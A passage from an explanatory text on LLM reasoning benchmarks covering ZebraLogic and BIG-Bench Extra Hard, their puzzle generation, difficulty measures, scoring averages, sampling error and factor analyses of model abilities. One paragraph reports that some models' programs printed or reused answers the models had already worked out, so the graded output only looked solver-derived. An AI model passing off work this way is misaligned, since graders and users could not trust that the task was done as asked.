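2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer is not in house 1.
4. The cook lives directly left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker is not in house 2.

Three names can go into three houses in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. The same holds for the drinks and the hobbies, so without the clues, the puzzle has 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible arrangements.

The milk drinker has a neighbour on the left (clue 4), so they can't be in house 1. Clue 6 rules out house 2, which leaves house 3. Eric therefore lives in house 3 (clue 2), and the cook lives in house 2 (clue 4). Arnold isn't in house 1, and Eric has house 3, so Arnold is in house 2 and drinks water (clue 5). Peter is therefore in house 1 and drinks tea. The photographer isn't in house 1, and the cook is in house 2, so Eric is the photographer and Peter is the gardener.

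| House | Name | Drink | Hobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peter | Tea | Gardening |
| 2 | Arnold | Water | Cooking |
| 3 | Eric | Milk | Photography |

Each step followed from the clues and earlier steps, so the solver never had to guess a value and check whether it led to a contradiction. Every clue is also necessary. Without clue 1, for example, Peter and Arnold could swap houses and take their drinks with them without violating any other clue.

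### The generator

A program produces such puzzles by starting from the solution, a grid it fills in at random. It then lists every statement of the permitted types that is true of that grid. For the grid above, the list would include "Peter drinks tea", "Arnold lives in house 2" and dozens of others. This full list makes a very easy puzzle because it gives the answer away.

The program then removes clues one at a time, choosing them by weighted random sampling. After each removal, a solver checks whether the remaining clues still allow only the original solution. Finally, the program uses templates to turn each remaining clue into an English sentence. The values come from 25 attributes, including hair colour, phone model and favourite smoothie.

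The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles, 40 for each of the 25 combinations of two to six houses and two to six attributes. The model is given one worked example, writes out its reasoning and gives a completed grid, which counts as correct only if every cell is right. Random guessing would solve a quarter of the puzzles with two houses and two attributes, but only about 2% of the full set.

This design makes it easy to adjust difficulty and, as with BBEH's generated tasks, to produce practice material. In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026) followed the published method to make 400 larger puzzles, with up to eight houses and ten attributes. Another team generated 30,000 puzzles to train a model.

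### Search space and Z3 conflicts

Lin and colleagues grade difficulty in two ways. The first is the size of the search space, which is the number of possible arrangements before any clues are applied. With N houses, each attribute's values can be assigned in N! ways, so M attributes allow (N!)^M arrangements. Three houses and four attributes give 6⁴ = 1,296 arrangements, four houses and five attributes give 24⁵, or about 8 million, and six houses and six attributes give 720⁶, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. For the same number of cells, a puzzle with more houses has a larger search space. Four houses and three attributes make 12 cells, as do three houses and four attributes, but allow 13,824 arrangements instead of 1,296.

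The formula's weakness is that it depends only on N and M and does not account for the clues. *Logic.py* (Kesseli, O'Hearn and Cabral, 2025) includes a puzzle with four houses, four attributes and 331,776 arrangements that can be solved by the same kind of direct deduction as the puzzle with 216. Two clues place the Samsung owner in house 2, a third puts the engineer in house 1, and the rest follows without guessing. With less helpful clues, a puzzle of the same size could require a solver to try several possibilities and abandon most of them.

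The other measure, the number of Z3 conflicts, is meant to capture that. Z3 is an automatic solver that assigns a value provisionally, works out the consequences, and backtracks if it reaches a contradiction. Each contradiction counts as one conflict. The count varies from run to run, so Lin and colleagues ran Z3 on each puzzle 32 times and took the average. A puzzle that Z3 can solve by direct deduction has few or no conflicts, however many arrangements it allows.

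Search-space size and the number of Z3 conflicts both tend to rise with grid size, so the original 1,000 puzzles are poorly suited to showing which one affects a language model's performance. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems*, separated the two measures with a 500-puzzle variant, ZebraLogic-Hard. Its search spaces are broadly similar in size to the original's, but Z3 runs into far more conflicts. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two reasoning models from OpenAI and Google, both scored below 90.4% on it. A model's score on puzzles of a given size is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how helpful the clues are.

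Neither measure captures every source of difficulty. *MultiZebraLogic* (2025), a multilingual relative of ZebraLogic, adds clues that are true but useless. Five of these lowered o3-mini's accuracy by about 15 percentage points (±7) on puzzles with four houses and five attributes, even though the grid stayed the same size and irrelevant clues give a solver nothing to search through. *MultiZebraLogic* claims that such clues fully explain why its puzzles are harder than the original ones. That seems too strong, because o3-mini solved 42% of *MultiZebraLogic*'s puzzles of this size, against 88% of ZebraLogic's large puzzles as a group, and 15 points account for only part of that gap.

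### What NP-completeness implies

Lin and colleagues also show that solving logic grid puzzles is NP-complete, by relating it to completing a partly filled Latin square (a grid in which each symbol appears once in every row and column). A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that solves every case in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

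The theorem implies that if puzzles keep growing, the hardest ones will probably take more time than any solver realistically has, whether it is Z3, a person or a language model. But it only covers the worst cases as size increases without limit. It doesn't show that a typical puzzle is hard, or at what size, between two houses and six, solvers should start to fail.

Even the largest ZebraLogic puzzles are easy for software in practice. Checking every arrangement of a six-by-six puzzle would take more than four years at a billion a second, but solvers avoid this because one contradiction can eliminate millions of arrangements at once. When Kesseli and colleagues combined a language model with a constraint solver, the whole benchmark took about 15 minutes on one server, with 100 puzzles running at a time. So a model's failure on a six-by-six puzzle has to be explained by how the model works,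 not by NP-completeness.

### The results of early 2025

When the benchmark was first released in July 2024, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 33.4% of the puzzles. By early 2025, Lin and colleagues had also tested reasoning models, which did far better. Their table groups the puzzles by search space.

| Model | Small (under 1,000) | Medium (up to 1 million) | Large (up to 1 billion) | X-Large (over 1 billion) | All |
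|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% | 78.7% |
| o1-preview | 98.1% | 88.2% | 59.5% | 17.0% | 71.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 36.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 31.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67.8% | 10.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 24.9% |
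| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.8% |

These scores are out of date, as o3-mini (high) has since reached 91.7%, but the way accuracy fell with puzzle size is still interesting. General-purpose models were competent on small puzzles and solved very few large ones. Reasoning models also became less accurate, but at much larger puzzle sizes.

There is little human data for comparison. The Hugging Face article reports its author's own average times, which were about 15 seconds for a two-by-two puzzle, a minute and a half for a three-by-three, and 10 to 15 minutes for a four-by-four. One person's times aren't a human baseline, but a four-by-four is only in the medium group, so most people would probably find the largest puzzles very laborious.

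### More attempts and longer reasoning

Lin and colleagues tried two ways of having a model use more computation on a puzzle, by attempting it many times and by reasoning for longer in a single attempt.

GPT-4o's score rose from 31.7% to 69.1% when it answered each puzzle 128 times and the researchers counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt matched the answer key. On large puzzles, its score rose from 2.5% to 49.0%. Luck can't explain this, because 128 random guesses would almost never include the one correct arrangement out of a million or more. GPT-4o could evidently solve many puzzles that it didn't solve reliably.

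Using the answer key to pick out the correct attempt is less artificial for these puzzles than it would be for other tasks. Only one arrangement satisfies all the clues, so a simple program could find the correct attempt without the key by checking each one against the clues.

GPT-4o couldn't reliably check its own answers. When the researchers asked it to look for mistakes and correct them, its score rose to 33.0%, but when they asked again it slipped to 32.1%. Even when they told it truthfully whether its answer was wrong, it reached only 34.8%. Majority voting over 32 attempts raised the score to 38.0%, and further attempts added nothing. Selecting answers with a separate model trained to rate them gave 33.9%. Checking a finished grid is far easier than solving the puzzle, because each clue involves only one or two columns. A model with a robust general ability to reason ought to manage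 it, so GPT-4o's failure to check its answers seems to be stronger evidence against its reasoning than its low score is.

Longer reasoning helped much more. The o1-preview model wrote an average of 5,346 hidden reasoning tokens per puzzle (a token is a word or part of one), and o1-mini wrote 5,145. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote 544 and 503 tokens of visible reasoning, roughly a tenth as much. On puzzles with up to about 20 Z3 conflicts, o1-preview used about 400 tokens per conflict, so the conflict count tracks some of the work the model has to do. Its reasoning stopped getting longer beyond 30 conflicts.

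Reasoning length doesn't fully explain accuracy, though. The full version of o1 also averaged around 5,000 tokens, but it solved 42.5% of the largest puzzles, compared with 17.0% for o1-preview. Something in its training must have made those tokens more useful. Within a single model, longer reasoning was associated with wrong answers, most likely because hard puzzles cause both. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) offers another possible reason. On BBEH's zebra puzzles, which have five to eight houses, models that reasoned at length often doubted and rechecked earlier steps instead of solving the puzzle.

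### The "curse of complexity"

Lin and colleagues call the decline in accuracy on harder puzzles the "curse of complexity". They argue that it persists with larger models and when models use more computation to answer, but their evidence is stronger for one of these claims than for the other.

ZebraLogic compares Meta's Llama models, from 3 billion to 405 billion parameters. Larger models did much better when the search space was below about a million arrangements. On small puzzles, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 39.4% and the 405-billion-parameter model solved 81.3%. Above a million arrangements, every Llama model scored close to zero. This supports only the conclusion that making these models bigger did not let them solve large puzzles with a short chain of reasoning. Size may still have helped, because these scores count only complete solutions and miss partial progress. Llama-3.1-405B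 filled in 45.8% of individual cells correctly, against 28.0% for the 70B model.

The claim about computation holds better for repeated attempts than for longer reasoning. Voting and self-checking barely moved the score. GPT-4o solved only 7.0% of the largest puzzles even when the answer key was used to choose among its attempts, while o1 solved 42.5% of them. The curse persisted in the sense that accuracy still fell as puzzles grew, but that is true of almost any solver with limited computation. It matters more how large puzzles can get before accuracy drops, and the reasoning models had raised that size considerably.

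As with BBEH's longer tasks, some of the decline comes from length alone, because a bigger grid has more cells to get wrong. On small puzzles, which average about eight cells, o1 solved 97.2% and GPT-4o solved 80.0%. If every cell had the same independent chance of error, o1 would solve about 90% of the largest puzzles, which average 29 cells, and GPT-4o would solve about 44%. They solved 42.5% and 0.5%. The number of cells therefore accounts for a small part of the fall, and most of it must come from the cells becoming harder to fill in. Errors aren't really independent, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

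The paper's abstract changed between the February 2025 preprint and the version published that summer at ICML, a machine learning conference. The phrase "complex non-monotonic reasoning" became "complex deductive tasks", and the "inherent constraints" on what current models can do became "fundamental constraints". Replacing "non-monotonic" was an improvement, because the term describes reasoning in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion, as with the conflicting rules in BBEH's BoardgameQA. An extra clue in a logic grid puzzle never cancels anything that already follows from the others. A solver may drop a provisional guess, but that is ordinary deduction from an assumption.

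Changing "inherent" to "fundamental" did not weaken the main claim, and the data supported neither word. The curve falls for every model available in early 2025, but it describes only those models. Establishing a fundamental constraint would require showing that further training or longer reasoning could not move the curve, and o1 had already moved it. *ZebraLogic* is more accurate in its lay summary, which says that larger models and extra tries don't "fully solve" the problem and that models which think step by step perform better.

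Jeon and colleagues suspect a more specific constraint, which is that most language models write from left to right. To revise an early decision, these models have to find it in a long text and redo everything after it. A diffusion language model can fill in a grid of blanks in any order and erase entries later. They trained LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on 30,000 puzzles. As it filled in a grid, they tracked its average confidence in its best guess for each remaining blank. This average often dropped suddenly after a wrong entry, so they used it to decide when to go back. The model solved 90.4% of ZebraLogic-Hard. Llama-3.1-8B, a left-to-right model of the same size, solved only 36.6% even when a checker guided its revisions.

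This is decent evidence that being able to revise a partial answer helps with such puzzles. It does little to show that left-to-right models face a fixed limit, since o1-type models already backtrack in their written reasoning. The result also shows that a puzzle score can be a poor measure of general ability. A heavily trained model with 8 billion parameters outscored GPT-5.4 on logic grids, but nobody would conclude that it reasons better in general.

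A low score on large puzzles can also come from the test conditions. Skaisgiris and colleagues limited unaided models to 4,096 tokens per answer on ZebraLogic, fewer than o1-preview used on average. Under that limit, the reasoning version of the open model Qwen3-30B solved 35.5% of the puzzles and none of the large ones, while the instruction-tuned version solved 70.9%. The researchers suggest that extended reasoning may confuse a model, but it seems likelier that the reasoning version ran out of tokens before it could answer.

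### Letting a solver do the deduction

Kesseli and colleagues at Meta instead gave the search to a constraint solver, which is software built for that task. In their system, Logic.py, a language model writes out the puzzle in a small programming language of the same name, a modified form of Python. The model first describes what a solution looks like, such as six houses, each with a different name and smoothie. It then writes a test that any correct solution must pass, with a line or two for each clue. For the clue that the dragonfruit smoothie lover lives somewhere to the left of the person in the ranch-style home, it writes that the first person's house number is less than the second's. The solver then finds an arrangement that passes the test.

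With Logic.py, Llama 3.1 70B rose from 24.9% to 91.4%, about 20 points above o1-preview. The comparison slightly favors Logic.py, because the system restarts whenever the model's code is invalid or its clues contradict one another, while the models on the leaderboard received no such warning. But restarts alone could hardly explain the 66-point gain.

The same model with the same parameters scored 24.9% and 91.4% on the same puzzles, so the two figures can't both measure how well it reasons. The first depends on reading the clues, combining them and keeping track of the consequences, while the second depends mainly on reading. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) lists three common errors that models make when they work through complex problems in words: drawing only one conclusion where several were available, drawing one that doesn't follow, and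 misunderstanding the problem statement. A solver removes the first two but not the third.

Translating a clue correctly is a skill, and arguably a kind of reasoning. Turning a messy scheduling problem into exact constraints is much of the intellectual work of solving it. But ZebraLogic tests this skill lightly, because its clues are literal and come from a handful of templates. The hard part of a large puzzle is combining the clues, and with Logic.py the model doesn't have to do that.

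Translation also gets harder as puzzles grow, though more slowly. More clues give the model more chances to mistranslate one. Logic.py's accuracy fell from 97.9% on easy puzzles to 88.9% on hard ones. Skaisgiris and colleagues built a similar system that also asks the model to try again if its translation allows more than one solution. With Devstral Small 2, an open model with 24 billion parameters, the system solved 97.9% of ZebraLogic. On their 400 larger puzzles, it did best with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, solving 94.2% of the smaller size group and 70.6% of the larger.

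The solver may not help models that already reason well. In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) compared six models on three kinds of scheduling problem and a sample of 100 ZebraLogic puzzles. In 15 of the 24 combinations of model and task, models did worse when they wrote a program for the problem than when they answered directly. The same was true in 12 of the 16 combinations that involved reasoning models. The researchers examined faulty programs by hand and found that the model had usually written a constraint incorrectly. Logic.py's large gain is therefore evidence mainly about models like Llama 3.1 70B, which could read the clues but not combine them.

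It is also hard to be sure that the solver, rather than the reasoning model, is doing the deduction. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) told three reasoning models to write a program and leave the solving to it. In 85% of 2,000 cases, the models worked on the solution anyway in their reasoning, and in 77% they reached a complete answer before writing any code. On ZebraLogic, they used 532 tokens per puzzle on this unrequested solving for the smallest third of the grids and 4,148 for the largest third.

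Most of that effort was wasted, since the programs usually computed the answer afresh. About 9% of the programs that ran reused some or all of the model's own answer, and a few only printed it. Grading only the final grid doesn't distinguish these programs from ones that search for the answer. On two of the scheduling tasks, the researchers prevented this reuse by replacing times, names and places with placeholders whose values the program received only when it ran. Without those values, the models did almost no solving of their own, and their accuracy did not fall, so on those tasks the score reflected how well they could state the problem.

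## How answers become a single score

To score a model on a benchmark, a program finds the final answer in each response, compares it with the answer key, and combines the marks for all the questions into one number. Choices at each step can change the score even if the model reasons no better or worse.

### Extracting and marking the answer

*ZebraLogic* requires answers in JSON, a text format that programs can read. The model writes its working in a "reasoning" field, then fills in a "solution" field house by house. A solved example in the prompt shows the model how to reason and how to lay out its answer. The researchers used the same prompt for every model and the same script to read the answers.

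A strict format makes answers easy to mark, but a model that solves the puzzle and then formats its answer incorrectly may get no credit. Scores can also depend on the testing software. EvalScope, a package for evaluating language models, runs ZebraLogic without the solved example by default. It also counts missing answers separately, which helps to distinguish a wrong grid from a missing one.

The number of attempts also affects the score. Lin and colleagues ran most models once with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. They couldn't restrict o1 to greedy decoding, so they ran it three times and took the best result. This gave o1 a small advantage if they chose the best of three complete runs, and a larger one if they chose the best answer to each puzzle, because o1 then had three chances at every puzzle and the other models had one.

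### Chance baselines

The chance baseline is the score that guessing would achieve. It is 8.4% for BBEH as a whole, but it varies by task. It is zero for seven tasks, including Object Counting and Temporal Sequences, because they have so many possible answers. It is 33.3% for BoardgameQA and 38.0% for Causal Understanding.

The same score can therefore mean different things on different tasks. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 40.0% on Causal Understanding, barely better than guessing, whereas 40% on Object Counting would show real skill. A common correction is (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the accuracy and c is the chance baseline. It gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. With this correction, o3-mini (high)'s 54.0% on Causal Understanding becomes about 26%. Neither BBEH nor ZebraLogic applies it to its main score, although both have low baselines overall.

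### Unfinished answers and the two sets of zebra puzzles

DeepSeek R1 solved 78.7% of ZebraLogic's puzzles but only 8.0% of BBEH's zebra puzzles, where guessing would have scored 15.4%. GPT-4o scored about the same on both, with 31.7% and 32.0%. R1 therefore looks far better than GPT-4o at logic grids on ZebraLogic but far worse on BBEH.

BBEH's puzzles have five to eight houses, compared with two to six in ZebraLogic, and they include distracting clues. ZebraLogic's puzzles average 10.4 clues, all of them necessary. R1 solved 28.5% of ZebraLogic's largest puzzles, so BBEH's were likely to be difficult for it. But BBEH's marking is more lenient, because ZebraLogic requires the whole grid, while BBEH's baseline of 15.4% implies that each question has only six or seven possible answers on average.

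A model that always gave some valid answer should get about 15% right by luck, so weak deduction alone can't explain a score of 8.0%. Kazemi and colleagues traced most below-chance scores, including R1's on Geometric Shapes, to answers that exceeded the length the model could handle and degenerated before reaching a final result.

This probably explains R1's result, and the baseline gives a rough idea of how often it happened. If R1's usable answers were at least as accurate as guesses, it gave usable answers to no more than about half the questions, since its score divided by the baseline is 8.0/15.4, or 0.52. If 80% of its usable answers were correct, it gave them to only a tenth of the questions. Both cases fit the score, but they suggest very different things about R1's ability to reason.

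Marking an unfinished answer wrong is fair when choosing a model, since an unfinished answer is no use to the user. A good reasoner should also reach a conclusion in a reasonable amount of space, and o3-mini (high) scored 67.5% on the same puzzles. But the score then measures reasoning and finishing together, so it can't show that R1 is unable to make the deductions, especially since R1 makes similar ones on ZebraLogic.

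### Whole puzzles and single cells

If a model swaps two hobbies in a six-by-six grid, 34 of the 36 cells are still correct, but the model scores zero for that puzzle on ZebraLogic's main measure. *ZebraLogic* also reports cell accuracy, the percentage of cells that a model fills in correctly, which gives partial credit.

The top model depends on the measure. o1 leads R1 on whole puzzles, 81.0% to 78.7%, but R1 leads o1 on cells, 80.5% to 78.7%. o1 scores lower on cells than on whole puzzles even though every cell in a solved puzzle is correct. This is probably because large puzzles, where o1 had most of its failures, contribute more cells. A six-by-six puzzle has nine times as many cells as a two-by-two one.

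The group results allow a rough estimate of how many cells each model got right in the puzzles it failed. If each model solved the different sizes within a group equally often, the puzzles o1 solved contain about 71% of all the cells, and those R1 solved contain about 66%. On that assumption, o1 got about a quarter of the cells right in its remaining puzzles, and R1 got about two-fifths. Apparently, either R1's wrong grids were closer to the solution or o1 more often failed to produce a readable grid.

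Cell accuracy also depends on whether a model gives complete, readable answers. Filling in every grid at random would get about 25% of the cells right, but Llama-3.1-8B got only 13.7%, probably because many of its answers were missing or unreadable.

Whole-puzzle accuracy seems the better measure of deduction, since a grid that violates a clue is not a solution. Cell accuracy is more useful for comparing models that solve almost no puzzles. o1's overall lead over R1 also depends on the mix of puzzle sizes, because R1 did better on the small and medium puzzles and o1 on the larger ones. The benchmark includes the same number of puzzles of each size, but a different mix would have been just as reasonable.

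### The micro average and the adjusted harmonic mean

BBEH has 23 task scores to combine. The micro average is the number of correct answers divided by the total number of questions, 4,520. It nearly equals the plain average of the task scores, because all but one of the tasks have the same number of questions.

Kazemi and colleagues prefer the adjusted harmonic mean. If a₁ to a₂₃ are a model's accuracies on the tasks, in percent, the formula is:

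H = 23 / [1/(a₁ + 1) + 1/(a₂ + 1) + … + 1/(a₂₃ + 1)]

The added 1 avoids division by zero when a model gets every question in a task wrong. The published scores match the formula only if the 1 stays in the final result, so the scale runs from 1 to 101.

BIG-Bench Extra Hard uses the harmonic mean because people apply language models to many kinds of problem, so a general reasoner should do well on all of them. A model can get a good ordinary average by excelling at a few tasks, even if it fails at others. The harmonic mean penalises those failures more heavily because a low accuracy has a large reciprocal. After 1 is added to each percentage, a task at 0% adds 1 to the sum of reciprocals, while a task at 50% adds only about 0.02.

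| Model | Micro average | Adjusted harmonic mean | BBEH Mini (micro average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 8.4% | 2.4% | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18.8% | 4.9% | 17.4% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 19.2% | 5.2% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 19.7% | 8.0% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 6.0% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.9% | 9.8% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 34.9% | 6.8% | 37.2% |
| o3-mini (high) | 54.2% | 44.8% | 56.7% |

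This is why people quote two different pairs of results from the BIG-Bench Extra Hard paper. The preprint's abstract gave harmonic means of 9.8% for the top general-purpose model and 44.8% for the top reasoning model. The abstract of the version published in July 2025 at ACL, a language-processing conference, gives micro averages of 23.9% and 54.2% for the same two models, though the published text still calls the harmonic mean the primary metric. Anyone comparing a newer result with these, such as the 74.4% that LLM Stats lists for Gemma 4 31B, needs to know which average it uses.

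### Why DeepSeek R1 scored below Gemini 2.0 Flash

R1's plain average across the 23 tasks is about 35%, compared with 24% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. R1 scored higher on 16 tasks, tied on one and scored lower on six, but its harmonic mean is lower, at 6.8% compared with 9.8%. The table shows how much the weakest tasks contribute to the sum of reciprocals.

| Task | R1 accuracy | R1 reciprocal | Flash accuracy | Flash reciprocal |
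|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object Properties | 0.0% | 1.000 | 1.5% | 0.400 |
| Temporal Sequences | 0.0% | 1.000 | 0.5% | 0.667 |
| Geometric Shapes | 1.5% | 0.400 | 35.0% | 0.028 |
| Buggy Tables | 4.5% | 0.182 | 3.5% | 0.222 |
| The other 19 tasks | – | 0.783 | – | 1.035 |
| Sum | – | 3.365 | – | 2.352 |

Dividing 23 by the sums gives 6.8 and 9.8. The two tasks on which R1 scored 0% account for about 59% of its sum. If R1 had scored 10% on both, its harmonic mean would have more than doubled, to 14.9%, while its plain average would have risen by less than one point.

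R1 needed even less improvement than that. Flash scored 1.5% and 0.5% on these two tasks, or three correct answers and one, out of 200 questions each. If R1 had answered two questions correctly on one task and three on the other, its harmonic mean would have been about 10.2%, ahead of Flash, so the ranking of the two models depends on five answers out of 4,520.

Unfinished answers may also have contributed. R1 scored below chance on four tasks: Object Properties, Geometric Shapes, Shuffled Objects and Zebra Puzzles. When Kazemi and colleagues compared Flash with the smaller Flash-Lite task by task, they replaced scores below chance with the chance baseline to reduce noise, but they did not do this for the main scores. Doing so would have raised R1 from 6.8% to 9.7% and Flash from 9.8% to 10.0%, making them nearly equal.

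### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only some of the questions its builders could have asked, so part of any score is luck. If a model's true accuracy is p and it answers n independent questions, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true accuracy. The error is largest when p is 50%, the value used in this table.

| Set of questions | Number | Standard error | 95% margin |
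|---|---|---|---|
| One BBEH task | 200 | 3.5 points | ±6.9 points |
| BBEH Mini | 460 | 2.3 points | ±4.6 points |
| Full BBEH | 4,520 | 0.7 points | ±1.5 points |

R1's micro average on the full BBEH is 11 points higher than Flash's, and the benchmark has enough questions for a gap that size to show that R1 answers more of them correctly. But a five-point gap between two models on a single task, or even on BBEH Mini, could easily be luck.

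BBEH Mini is an example of this. The R1-distilled Qwen 32B, a model smaller than R1 and trained on its outputs, scored slightly higher than Gemma 3 27B on the full benchmark but two points lower on Mini. Mini is enough to check quickly whether a model scores nearer 20% or 50%, but it can't rank models with similar scores.

The harmonic mean is noisier still, because it gives heavy weight to tasks with only a few correct answers. Mini has just 20 questions per task, so a model with a true accuracy of 5% on a task would get none of them right about 36% of the time. Kazemi and colleagues thought the harmonic mean might be too noisy for Mini and reported only the micro average.

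The same problem affects the full benchmark. When Inspect Evals reran GPT-4o on Kazemi and colleagues' tasks, its plain average fell slightly, but its harmonic mean rose from 6.0% to 7.9%. Four more correct answers in total across Buggy Tables, Object Properties and Temporal Sequences caused the rise, and on their own would have brought the harmonic mean to 8.2%. Having many questions overall therefore does not make the harmonic mean reliable for a model that scores near zero on several tasks.

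Sampling error also weakens the comparison between o1 and R1 on ZebraLogic. They differ by 2.3 points on 1,000 puzzles, and the standard error of that difference is about 1.8 points if their errors are independent. Both models attempted the same puzzles, which probably makes the true uncertainty a little smaller, but o1 also had the benefit of three runs. The overall result is best treated as a tie. On the largest puzzles, o1 led by 14 points, about three standard errors, so luck in the choice of puzzles probably doesn't explain that gap.

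### Whether evenness indicates general reasoning

Rewarding even performance makes sense because general reasoning, by definition, should carry over from one kind of problem to another. Suppose a developer trains a model so heavily on ten of BBEH's tasks that it scores 100% on them but 0% on the other 13. Its plain average would be 43.5%, the same as that of a model that scores 43.5% on every task. The second model is clearly the better candidate for a general reasoner, and the harmonic mean reflects this: it would be 1.8% for the first model and 44.5% for the second.

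The harmonic mean also reveals differences that the micro average hides and that matter when choosing a model for varied work. The Gemini Thinking model that Kazemi and colleagues used as a reference came within about two points of R1 on the micro average, but its harmonic mean was 20.2%, three times R1's. R1 scored 0% on two tasks, while the Gemini model must have scored above 0% on every task, because even one 0% would make a harmonic mean that high impossible.

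But the penalty is extreme. A model that scores 100% on 22 tasks and 0% on the last would have a harmonic mean of 18.9%, about the same as a model that scores 18% on every task. Few people would say that the two reason equally well in general, since the first fails only one task, perhaps because of an answer format or an output limit, while the second gets most questions wrong on every task.

The size of the penalty also depends on an arbitrary constant. The formula needs a positive number to avoid dividing by zero, but that number doesn't have to be 1. If it had been 10, R1 would have beaten Flash by 27.2 to 25.4.

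The formula also treats equally weak performances differently depending on the answer format. GPT-4o scored 22.5% on Boolean Expressions, where guessing would score 20%, and 0.5% on Buggy Tables, where guessing would score zero. Both results show almost no success beyond guessing. Yet Buggy Tables adds about 16 times as much to GPT-4o's sum of reciprocals, because guessing can't raise the score there. Correcting each task for chance before averaging would remove much of this distortion.

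People's abilities are uneven too. A good logician may know nothing about sport and have a poor sense of humour, but low scores on BBEH's sport and humour tasks would be weak evidence against the logician's general reasoning. The argument for evenness is strongest when all the tasks require inference and differ mainly in subject or form, which is only partly true of BBEH.

Kazemi and colleagues are right that uneven performance counts against generality, and a micro average alone would hide it. But their formula is too sensitive to the lowest few scores to settle which of two uneven models reasons more generally. R1's harmonic mean shows that it failed badly on some tasks, but is poor evidence that Flash, which did worse on most of the benchmark, is the better general reasoner. The lead of o3-mini (high) is much more secure because the model ranks first on both averages and its lowest task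 score is 16.0%.

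## Whether scores on different reasoning tests rise together

If models have a general ability to reason, those that do well on one reasoning test should also do well on others. o3-mini (high) led on both of BBEH's averages, which fits that expectation, but one model can't establish a pattern. Researchers have looked for a pattern by applying factor analysis to the scores of dozens or thousands of models. Psychologists have used this method on human test scores for more than a century.

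### How factor analysis works

The method starts from the correlations between tests. A correlation of 1 means that models' scores on two tests rise together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that they show no overall tendency to rise or fall together. The analyst then looks for one or more unobserved quantities, called factors, that could have produced all the correlations.

The simplest version has a single factor, g. It treats a model's score on test a as the sum of two parts:

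score on a = λₐ × g + sₐ

This is x = Lf + e again, with only one ability in f. The analyst first rescales the scores and g to give each a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. The test's loading, λₐ, measures how strongly the test depends on g. The term sₐ contains everything peculiar to the test, including its subject, its answer format and luck.

Because g and sₐ are independent, the test's variance is the sum of λₐ² from the factor and 1 − λₐ² from the specific part. A test with a loading of 0.81 therefore shares 0.81², or about 66%, of its variance with the factor, and the other 34% is specific to the test.

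In this model, two tests correlate only because both depend on g, so their correlation is the product of their loadings. Suppose tests a and b correlate at 0.72, a and c at 0.63, and b and c at 0.56. The square of a's loading is then 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so its loading is 0.9. The same method gives 0.8 for b and 0.7 for c. With 12 tests there are 66 correlations but only 12 loadings, so a single factor may fail to reproduce them all. In that case the analyst adds more factors.

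A general factor is a factor on which every test has a substantial positive loading. If there is one, models differ mainly along a single dimension, so a few scores are enough to predict many others. An index that merges many benchmarks into one number, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, depends on this pattern.

Finding that a single factor fits the scores on different tests does not show what that factor represents. Across the cities of a country, the numbers of dentists, bakeries and bus stops all correlate, and a single factor would fit them very well, but that factor would just be population. A factor also describes differences between the models in a sample rather than anything inside one model, so if every model could reason equally well, reasoning would produce no factor.

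### One factor or three

The earliest of four large analyses, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), used the scores of GPT-3-era models on HELM, a collection of language tasks. It found three factors, which Burnell and colleagues interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next word).

The three later analyses each found one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took their scores from a public leaderboard of open models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used ten current benchmarks of science, mathematics, coding and related skills. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*,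 ran every model themselves on their WILD collection, which includes all 23 BBEH tasks.

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, with 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor with 65.6%, plus a smaller one for knowledge and reading |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% |
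| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 | One component with almost 70%, and up to three worth keeping |

The percentages come from slightly different methods, so small gaps between them mean little. The tests in Ilić and Gignac's sample had an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human cognitive tests. The correlation was higher partly because nine of their 12 tests consisted of questions from a single multiple-choice exam, MMLU, so any model that handled its format well would score higher on all nine.

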